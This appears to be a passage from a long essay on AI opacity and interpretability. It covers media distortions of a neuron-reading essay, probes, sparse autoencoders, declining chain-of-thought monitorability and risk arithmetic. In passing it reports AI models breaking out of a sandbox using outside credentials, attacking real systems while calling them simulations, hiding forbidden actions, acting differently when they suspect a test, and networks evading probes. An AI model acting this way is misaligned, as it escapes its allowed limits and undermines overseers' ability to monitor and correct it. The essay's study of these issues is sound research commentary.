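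Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts included a related question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Only 20 per cent of respondents gave this better than even odds.

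Nobody can check these answers until 2028, and the respondents were AI researchers, so the survey can't show that generalists are wrong. The question also bears only indirectly on the opacity argument, because a model whose written reasoning was honest could tell users its true reasons without any white-box tool, and researchers might be able to read a model's goals with equipment that no user has. Still, a generalist who looked to AI researchers for advice in 2023 and adopted their majority view would not have expected models to become transparent soon.

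### Errors in both directions

Andreessen Horowitz did overstate how transparent models are. In written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the firm acknowledged that people who want safety rules often mention the black-box problem. It then claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The best-known advance of that autumn was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which dealt only with a tiny model. Anthropic did not publish comparable results for a commercial model until 2024, and in 2025 Amodei was still writing that the problem was urgent.

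Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. That settles whether the claim was true, but not whether the firm believed it. Its staff may have misunderstood the research, or they may have known the claim was false and hoped the Lords didn't. Only a misunderstanding would be an example of a generalist misjudging the evidence.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, had no such interest in the outcome. His Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explained the same Anthropic paper to general readers. He began by telling them that "we can't look inside an AI at all". This was untrue, since Hewitt and Liang had been testing probes in 2019, and Alexander later described a neuron that researchers had studied in an older image model. He then wrote that Anthropic claimed to have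 looked inside an AI and "seen its soul". He was partly joking, and he warned that he might only just understand the subject. But a reader who remembered those two lines would have thought models were completely opaque before the paper, and would have greatly overestimated how transparent they were afterward.

Alexander also wrote that GPT-4 has more than 100 billion neurons. OpenAI has kept the number secret, but he almost certainly confused neurons with weights. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons, or roughly 5,000 weights per neuron. At that ratio, a network with 100 billion neurons would have about 500 trillion weights. The mistake makes reading a model neuron by neuron look like a task thousands of times larger than it is.

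Journalists often quote experts to argue that models are opaque, and these quotations can be out of date. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* (2026), a Spanish article about Cammarata's essay, quotes Hinton as telling Wired that we really don't know how neural networks work. He said this in 2019, so it isn't evidence of what the tools of 2026 can read. The article also quotes Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who said in 2024 that he didn't expect us ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons. That is a forecast about future tools, and he added that researchers could still find interesting clues.

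The article itself reported, more carefully, that these scientists do not *completely* understand how language models organise and use what they have learned. This is true, and would still be true if researchers understood 95 per cent of it. "Nobody knows how AI works" drops the qualification, and readers are likely to remember the shorter version.

### Alexander's second attempt

In 2026 Alexander wrote a longer guide to interpretability for Astral Codex Ten. He describes the guide as a log and reference document for himself. He is the kind of careful outsider the question is about, and his claims are specific enough to compare with the research.

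| Claim in the guide | What researchers have found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers looked for neurons that each match one concept and learned that "nothing like that existed" | Amodei says a few neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, and Cammarata thinks most have one main job | Overstates opacity |
| Methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models | Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and changed its answers with one of them | Overstates opacity |
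| Maps of features generally did no better than simpler methods at useful work | Google DeepMind's team, AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues all found much the same | Right |
| A probe is only as good as the examples behind it | Natarajan and colleagues' AUROC ranged from 0.984 to 0.374, depending on the kind of deception | Right |
| A network can "trivially evade" a probe used in training | In Fel and colleagues' experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell to 57 per cent in one version but stayed between 87 and 90 per cent in the others | Too strong |

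Alexander may have written the guide before Fel and colleagues published their results in November 2026, in which case he could hardly have taken them into account. He also warned that removing a concept from a network would damage related concepts so much that the model would probably be useless. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy while keeping nearly all the other benefits of training. But sycophancy is a tendency, and removing a whole concept, such as race, may be harder.

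Alexander's explanation of probes gives readers the right general idea but leaves out a step. He imagines a network with three neurons, averages its activations on texts about cats, and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), which he suggests might be the direction for "cat". Researchers usually also subtract the average activations on other texts. If that average were (0.7, 0, 0.05), the corrected direction would be (0.1, 0, 0.3). Alexander's direction depends mainly on the first neuron, which is active whatever the text is about, whereas the corrected one depends mainly on the third.

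He also reports that Claude Mythos Preview "knew it was in a test" between 8 and 17 per cent of the time, according to a probe Anthropic used before releasing the model. "Knew" overstates what a probe can show, because the percentage depends on the threshold researchers set for counting a detection. But he cites the document and section number, so readers can check the claim.

Alexander also got the number of neurons about right this time, putting it in the millions. His mistakes tend to make models seem more opaque than they are, and none would lead a reader to think that researchers can read a model's goals. A few claims from one guide can't establish a general tendency, but they count against the idea that an outsider who takes some trouble will still badly misunderstand the subject.

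### What people made of one essay in October 2026

Cammarata's essay on neurons gave many people something to summarise at the same time. He calls it informal and a working hypothesis. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early reviewers felt unanchored when he removed his figure of about 90 per cent, so he put it back with a warning to treat it as a rough guide.

Cammarata's argument, as quoted by Zvi, has four steps. First, networks learn by one principle, so researchers can study them directly. Second, with modern tools, this goes better than most people expect. Third, each thing researchers learn makes the next easier to work out. Fourth, direct study might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. Cammarata marks only the last step "Highly speculative". But near the top of the essay he makes the much bolder claim that "We can now understand most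 neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", so readers who stopped there had some reason to be excited.

The next day, 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, told Chinese readers that Cammarata had overturned everything, that AI is not a black box and that 99 per cent of its neurons are clearly visible. In Cammarata's essay, the 99 per cent figure refers to the last layer of an old image model that he had rebuilt and retrained. His estimate for a language model was lower and preliminary.

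Xataka had a similar but milder problem. Its headline said a scientist believes he is about to solve the mystery of how AI works, but the article explained that he was offering an ambitious hypothesis without definitive proof.

Other journalists were careful. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), written for Brazilian readers, said near the beginning that the hypothesis does not show that anyone can fully understand or control AI systems. It added that making a system more readable isn't the same as being able to find and prevent any dangerous behaviour. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reported a warning from Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, that the findings had not been peer reviewed, but it also said the research suggests models are "simpler than believed".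 Cammarata thinks models are easier to read than people believed, but he calls their enormous size the bad news.

Some mistakes made models seem neither more nor less opaque than they are. Hindustan Times described the cat-and-car neuron as responding to foxes and cars, and IBTimes UK rounded 1.7 per cent up to 2. Errors like these could be very common without biasing anyone's view of opacity.

The essay also changed after people had summarised it. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised it on 30 October to clarify that his V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars. A journalist who accurately reported the first version would have repeated a claim that Cammarata later qualified.

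### Excitement at OpenAI, less of it among specialists

Some of the strongest praise came from people at an AI company who don't work on interpretability. Ball wrote that it "may be one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Evžen Wybitul, whom Zvi quotes, joked that half the posts he saw were from OpenAI people outside interpretability "painting the post as the second coming of Christ", and the other half were from interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, saying it was fine. This is one person's impression of social media and doesn't quote Gao, but the other specialists' reactions are consistent with it.

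Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several of them from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture.

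The fact that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job doesn't mean that Hilton or Cammarata is badly wrong, because they are measuring something different. If you could name the job of 90 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, you would have about 276,000 descriptions. If you also counted every pair of neurons as something to explain, there would be about 47 billion more items, and your descriptions would cover roughly 0.0006 per cent of the total. Hilton may have had some other measure in mind, and most pairs of neurons probably don't matter. But the example shows that the percentage of a model that is "understood" can be almost anything, depending on what is counted.

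Ball's essay for Hyperdimensional, published within about a week, was much more cautious than his social media post. He wrote that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about the neurons but wrong about what they mean for the field. He also reminded readers that in 2024 he had doubted whether anyone would ever explain neural networks perfectly. Someone would count him as greatly overrating transparency only if they judged his beliefs by the post rather than the essay.

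Even that careful essay includes an example that a reader could easily misremember. To show how a neuron might make sense after all, Ball imagines one that responds to sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. He says clearly that he made this neuron up, but it is more vivid than most of the real examples, and someone who retells it a month later may forget that it was invented.

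Zvi, another outsider, did better than many people closer to the work. He called the essay a solid contribution, though overstated in some ways, and noticed that its 90 per cent figure was not comparable to the 1.7 per cent figure from 2023.

By late November, the papers by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap had made it harder to dismiss the narrower claim about neurons as a hunch. But neither paper found a goal that nobody had planted, so they didn't support the view that alignment was nearly solved. The enthusiasts had overrated how much the essay would help with safety, and Potts may have given its claim about neurons too little credit.

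According to Newsroom America, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He also acknowledged that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay appeared after a summer in which AI companies' agents had repeatedly escaped their limits, so people in the industry had reasons to want it to be true.

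### Specialists were wrong too

Generalists could not have relied on reading specialists more closely to avoid most mistakes, because many specialists had themselves placed too much hope in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). After disappointing results with SAEs, Google DeepMind's team changed its overall research approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Smith, Nanda and six other members of the team in December 2025, describes a shift over the previous year away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and check its progress against measurable results.

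In his 2023 essay, Alexander passed on the excitement about SAEs, much of which came from the researchers. An accurate summary would have done the same. So before blaming an outsider's summary for an error, it is worth checking what specialists believed at the time.

Specialists may have erred in the other direction as well. Cammarata now believes that he and most of the field were too pessimistic about reading neurons directly. In one example that Zvi reproduces, a neuron in a large language model fired on the letters "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them, so the neuron's firing had seemed less consistent than it was because nobody could read the input.

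Researchers also summarise their own models, and those summaries can mislead them. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automatically generated description of the neuron that adds "John" for both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John did not mention John. Earlier studies often used descriptions of this kind. Tigges and colleagues found a "Colorado" neuron that, in rare cases, also responds to tornadoes. The label is a reasonable shorthand, but a reader who sees only the label won't know about the tornadoes.

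This makes it harder to say that generalists in particular misjudge opacity. If specialists overrated one tool and underrated another, an outsider who followed them closely would have made both mistakes. The outsider's errors would have consistently gone in one direction for a year or two at a time, then switched to the other.

### How summaries distort research

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise research for them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

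Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by language models with summaries by people. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. That description is slightly too broad, because the figure behind it, 4.85, is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10 per cent of human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 0.54 for the models, which is a probability of 35 per cent, or three and a half times as likely. If 40 per cent of human summaries overgeneralised, the probability for the models would be 76 per cent, which is less than twice as likely. The bias is large in either case.

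The study did not cover interpretability papers, and its models were from 2025 or earlier, but the type of mistake is familiar. A finding about certain patients in one trial becomes a general claim about what a drug does. In the same way, a headline written by a person turned "99 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a retrained image model" into "99 per cent of neurons".

Overgeneralising can make models look more opaque as well as more transparent. If a paper reports that SAEs did worse than probes on certain tasks, someone who summarises it too broadly will say that SAEs don't work, or even that interpretability has failed. Whether readers overestimate or underestimate how opaque models are depends on which results reach them. Those results may have been very different after October 2026 from a year earlier, when the news about SAEs was mostly bad.

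### Checking a summary

A reader can catch most of these mistakes with four questions. A newspaper could easily print this claim: "A simple probe can tell with 99 per cent accuracy when an AI is about to sabotage its code." The claim resembles findings from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on sleeper agents.

1. **Which model?** The researchers tested only the sleeper agents, and did not show that the same probe works on the chatbots people use. For other claims, it also helps to ask which part of the model the researchers examined, as with the 99 per cent of neurons.
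2. **Planted or natural?** Somebody planted this behaviour, so a model that became deceptive by itself might be harder to detect. It is also worth checking whether the researchers read a goal, or only a concept or a habit.
3. **Compared with what?** The probe's AUROC was 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An AUROC isn't an accuracy rate either.
4. **Who says so?** Anthropic made both the models and the probe. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the researchers reported the random directions themselves, but a repetition by outsiders would add to it. Cammarata's essay raises the same question, since he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that IBTimes UK reports was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. So does Andreessen Horowitz's evidence to the Lords.

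With those answers, the newspaper's sentence could read: "In models that Anthropic trained to sabotage code, a simple probe scored a dangerous prompt higher than a safe one 99 per cent of the time, and the best of 1,000 random guesses did so 95 per cent of the time."

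## Working out how much the evidence should move a risk estimate

The argument that we cannot tell what goals an AI has is mainly about systems more capable than today's. An interpretability tool that works on current models should therefore change a risk estimate only to the extent that it, or a similar tool, will also work on later ones.

### Less of the reasoning is in words

The easiest way to learn what a model's goals are is to read its chain of thought. Models write down their reasoning partly because some problems take more steps than they can do in a single pass. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, passes each token through 126 layers before it has to produce the next token. If a problem takes more steps than those layers can do, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as you might with a long multiplication.

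In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. The opportunity lasts only while models need to write down their reasoning and what they write is informative. The paper had co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including, as Gizmodo notes, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

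In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning that someone who reads Astra's reasoning is less able to tell what it is doing. Astra did worse than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

Fortune (2026) reported a likely cause. Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which a network passes its activations through some of its layers several times before writing each token. Looping all 126 of Llama's layers four times, for example, would give it 504 steps per token. Part of Astra's reasoning is therefore never put into words. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers complained that The Information, which broke the story, had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the design. OpenAI itself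 acknowledges that monitorability has fallen. It now runs misalignment monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar finding from Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a finding about ability, and the model may still write out its reasoning most of the time. But if a model can reason without writing, a lack of written reasoning no longer shows that it hasn't reasoned.

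Good behaviour in tests is also becoming harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could not be completed without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes it harder to predict what they will do in real use.

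The suspicion could bias the result either way, since Mythos 5 attacked real computers while describing them as a simulation.

These reports don't establish that each new model will be harder to read than the last. GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, since Zvi names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest at the frontier in *AI #197*. Developers also have some choice in how readable their models are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. Good intentions may not be enough, because a reading can become misleading once developers train a model against it, even by accident, as Redwood Research argues about written reasoning in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

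Written reasoning is black-box evidence, and losing it doesn't make a model's internals unreadable. Developers of a looped network can still record all its activations on every pass. But they would have to rely more on probes and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are harder to use and easier to misread than written reasoning.

### Cleaner neurons and a better lens

The best reason to expect today's white-box methods to work on larger models is Cammarata's claim that those models have cleaner neurons. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work should lower our estimates of how difficult some tasks are, but doesn't show that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Larger models also have more parts to put together. Cleaner neurons make it easier for researchers to read concepts, but that trend might continue for years without making goals any easier to find.

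Researchers are also improving the tools, including some that read steps a model doesn't write down. In Amodei's example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin", even though "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens is meant to read concepts like this from a network's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a calculation would change if each earlier number rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the average to translate activations into words.

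Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions give very noisy tables, which distort the average. If three positions give 2, 2 and −10 for the same entry, the average is −2, which has the wrong sign. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, it mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Without the −10, the average in the example is 2.

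The new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's preliminary experiment. If it holds up, a lens could replace some of the written reasoning that newer models leave out. However, an intermediate step such as "Texas" is part of reaching an answer, not a goal.

For now, the evidence against carry-over deserves somewhat more weight. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the loss of readability in their own most capable models, even though they had a commercial reason to play it down. The most detailed evidence for cleaner neurons comes from smaller, open models.

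### Why two teams stopped aiming for full understanding

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from reverse-engineering, for practical reasons. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on a case from Anthropic, where researchers studied a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, worked better than more complicated methods. Nanda concluded that interpretability researchers should test their work on proxy tasks, which resemble the safety problem they care about and can be scored today. An example might be getting a model to behave as though nobody were testing it.

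Smith, Nanda and their colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only after those have failed. They still see a place for curiosity-driven research if it has a time limit and ends with a proxy task. This is sensible advice, but one of the simple methods they list became less informative in Astra nine months later.

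Nanda had also become pessimistic about the original aim. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. By contrast, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It cites progress in finding circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task) that are both simpler and more faithful to what the network does, and argues that this kind of understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

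Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, but gave different reasons. For years it had mainly tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the decline of written reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team will concentrate on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic science.

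Anthropic's change is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible, because an organization can move researchers to more urgent work without deciding that their earlier research was hopeless. The change probably does make full understanding less likely to arrive soon. DeepMind's change is stronger evidence, because the team was responding partly to how its methods had performed.

If your estimate of the risk is low because you expected researchers to understand networks completely before very capable systems arrive, you have reason to raise it. If you were only counting on partial tools that catch some problems, you have less reason to do so, because both teams are now putting more of their effort into such tools.

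### Amodei's target for 2027

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035).

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both predictions came true on those dates, the MRI would arrive at least three years after the systems it is most needed for. Amodei called this a race. He hoped that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but even a full two years would be shorter than the gap.

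With 2027 a few weeks away, the nearer target looks unlikely unless Amodei meant the end of that year. In the hardest test with a planted goal, auditors using NLAs succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the cybersecurity incidents. But "most model problems" covers much more than hidden goals, including faults such as answering an English question in Russian, which NLAs have already helped to explain.

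At its weakest, "most" means just over half. It is worth asking what a tool that good would do to the risk.

### A simple calculation

Earlier, the risk from a dangerous goal was $q(1-d)r$, where $q$ is the chance that training produces such a goal, $r$ is the chance that it leads to catastrophe if nobody stops it, and $d$ is the share of cases that developers find and fix in time. Finding and fixing are different jobs, so it helps to separate them. If $c$ is the share of dangerous goals that developers catch and $f$ is the share of those that they correct, then $d = cf$ and

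$$
P(\text{catastrophe}) = q\,r\,(1-cf).
$$

Suppose the risk would be 3 per cent if developers caught nothing. If they catch half of all dangerous goals and correct 80 per cent of those, they remove 40 per cent of the risk, which leaves 1.8 per cent. The table gives the results for other values.

| Share caught | Half of those corrected | 80% corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.63% | 2.40% | 2.25% |
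| 50% | 2.25% | 1.80% | 1.50% |
| 90% | 1.65% | 0.84% | 0.30% |

Fixing problems matters as much as detecting them. If developers fix only half of what they find, even a perfect tool leaves a risk of 1.5 per cent. When Yudkowsky objects that a clear reading wouldn't show anyone how to build a safe system, he is in effect claiming that $f$ is small.

Uncertainty about future models weakens the effect further. Suppose a tool has an even chance of working as well on very capable systems as it does now, and otherwise will catch nothing. The risk is then 2.4 per cent, halfway between 1.8 and 3 per cent.

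We can use the same method to estimate roughly how much one experiment should matter. If future auditors found dangerous goals as often as the auditors with NLAs found the planted one, and developers corrected 80 per cent of what the auditors found, a risk of 3 per cent would fall to about 2.6 per cent. This is a real improvement, but it would hardly settle a disagreement between someone who thinks the risk is 3 per cent and someone who thinks it is 0.3 per cent.

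The calculation also assumes that the goals developers catch are as dangerous as the ones they miss. They may well be less dangerous, because a system that is good at hiding a goal is probably good at other things too. For example, 100 systems might have dangerous goals, with half of them clumsy at hiding those goals and half skilful. Each clumsy system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each skilful one has a 10 per cent chance. A tool that catches all the clumsy systems and none of the skilful ones catches half of the total. But correcting 80 per cent of the systems it catches removes only about 13 per cent of the risk, so a risk estimate of 3 per cent falls to 2.6 per cent rather than 1.8.

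A tool that reads goals also wouldn't stop people from misusing an obedient system. If half of the 3 per cent comes from misuse, catching half of all dangerous goals and correcting 80 per cent of those caught lowers the total to 2.4 per cent.

A good tool could make people careless. If developers relied on it to release powerful systems that they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, the risk before detection might rise from 3 to 5 per cent. Removing 40 per cent of that risk would leave 3 per cent, the same as without the tool.

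### The gap between AI experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports both figures and adds that both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90 per cent. So the superforecasters weren't simply doubting that the technology would arrive.

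Could they have been so much less worried because they expected developers to notice and fix dangerous goals? Suppose the two groups agree about everything else and the experts expect developers to catch nothing. The superforecasters' estimate then requires

$$
3\% \times (1-d) = 0.38\%, \qquad d = 1-\frac{0.38}{3} \approx 0.87 .
$$

They would have to expect developers to catch and correct about 87 per cent of dangerous goals, for example by catching 93.5 per cent and correcting 93.5 per cent of those. If developers could correct only 80 per cent of the goals they caught, even perfect detection would leave a risk of 0.6 per cent, which is higher than the superforecasters' figure.

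The requirement is probably higher than 87 per cent, because experts surely expect developers to catch some dangerous goals. If they expect 40 per cent to be caught and corrected, their 3 per cent estimate implies a 5 per cent risk without detection. The superforecasters would then have to expect about 92 per cent to be caught and corrected.

These calculations treat each median as one person's opinion and assume that all of the estimated risk comes from dangerous goals. If some of the experts' 3 per cent came from misuse, detection would be even less likely to explain the gap.

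A smaller disagreement about detection could still explain part of the gap. Suppose a superforecaster thinks dangerous goals are half as common as the experts think, half as likely to lead to extinction, and half as likely to escape detection and correction. Her estimate would be an eighth of the experts' 3 per cent, or 0.375 per cent, which is almost exactly the median superforecaster's figure. If she then learned that developers would catch nothing, her estimate would double to 0.75 per cent, a quarter of the experts' figure.

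The dates also make it unlikely that bad summaries of interpretability research produced the gap. The tournament took place in 2022. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, and the audits of planted goals and the first NLAs came later. Superforecasters could have been too hopeful about future tools, but exaggerated reports of those findings can't have misled them.

### Eight weeks of argument

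The institute looked for the causes of the disagreement more directly in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

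The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. But many participants didn't attribute their changes to anything they had heard in the project.

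These newer estimates don't replace the tournament's, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly and asked about a broader outcome than extinction. But they do make detection look even less plausible as the whole explanation. To get from 20 per cent to 0.12 per cent by detection alone, the sceptics would have to expect developers to catch and correct 99.4 per cent of dangerous goals.

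The institute found four main sources of disagreement about the long term:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how common it will be for AI systems to develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Interpretability is not on this list, though it could affect two of the items. Reading the goals of many networks would help to show how common dangerous goals are, and a reliable warning could improve society's response. The sceptics' comments quoted by the institute are about other things, such as whether a 1 per cent risk should count as high. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying just as they would to a 25 per cent chance.

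The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' views closest together. One of the best was whether the evaluators now called METR would find AI systems capable of dangerous autonomy, including avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

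Much of the rest came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how many large mammals died out after people reached their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. The opacity argument is one of these, so a sceptic who distrusts all such arguments can reject it without having a view about interpretability.

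The sceptics were not confident that people would stay in control forever. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. An estimate of 30 per cent would be strangely high from people who thought developers would always be able to find and fix dangerous goals. The sceptics seem to have expected AI to become dangerous more slowly than the concerned group did.

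The project did not directly test whether learning more about interpretability would change anyone's mind. It covered AI risk as a whole, and the concerned participants were not necessarily interpretability researchers. But by the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and they still disagreed widely. This counts against the idea that the superforecasters were missing some simple fact the experts could have told them.

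### How the same knowledge can raise or lower an estimate

Learning more about interpretability can lower a person's risk estimate as well as raise it. The person in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that a tool will carry over to very capable systems, so her estimate is 2.4 per cent. If she learns that it will, her estimate should fall to 1.8 per cent. If she learns that it won't, her estimate should rise to 3 per cent. If she would raise her estimate in both cases, it is already too low, and she should raise it before finding out.

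This applies to experts as well as generalists. Nanda has become less hopeful about interpretability and Cammarata more hopeful, so expertise alone doesn't determine which way an estimate moves. An expert who had accepted that networks are almost completely opaque might reasonably become less worried after seeing what an NLA can find.

A successful tool can also raise a risk estimate, because catching dangerous goals shows that they exist. Suppose an expert thinks that 10 per cent of very capable systems will have a dangerous goal and that each such goal has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That gives a risk of 3 per cent per system before detection. She expects auditors to catch half of these goals and developers to correct 80 per cent of those caught, so her estimate is 1.8 per cent.

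The auditors then examine 100 systems. If they find dangerous goals in 2 of them, and their tool catches half, about 4 of the 100 had them, and her estimate should fall to about 0.7 per cent. If they find them in 10, about 20 had them, and her estimate should double to 3.6 per cent, even though the tool worked as well as she had expected.
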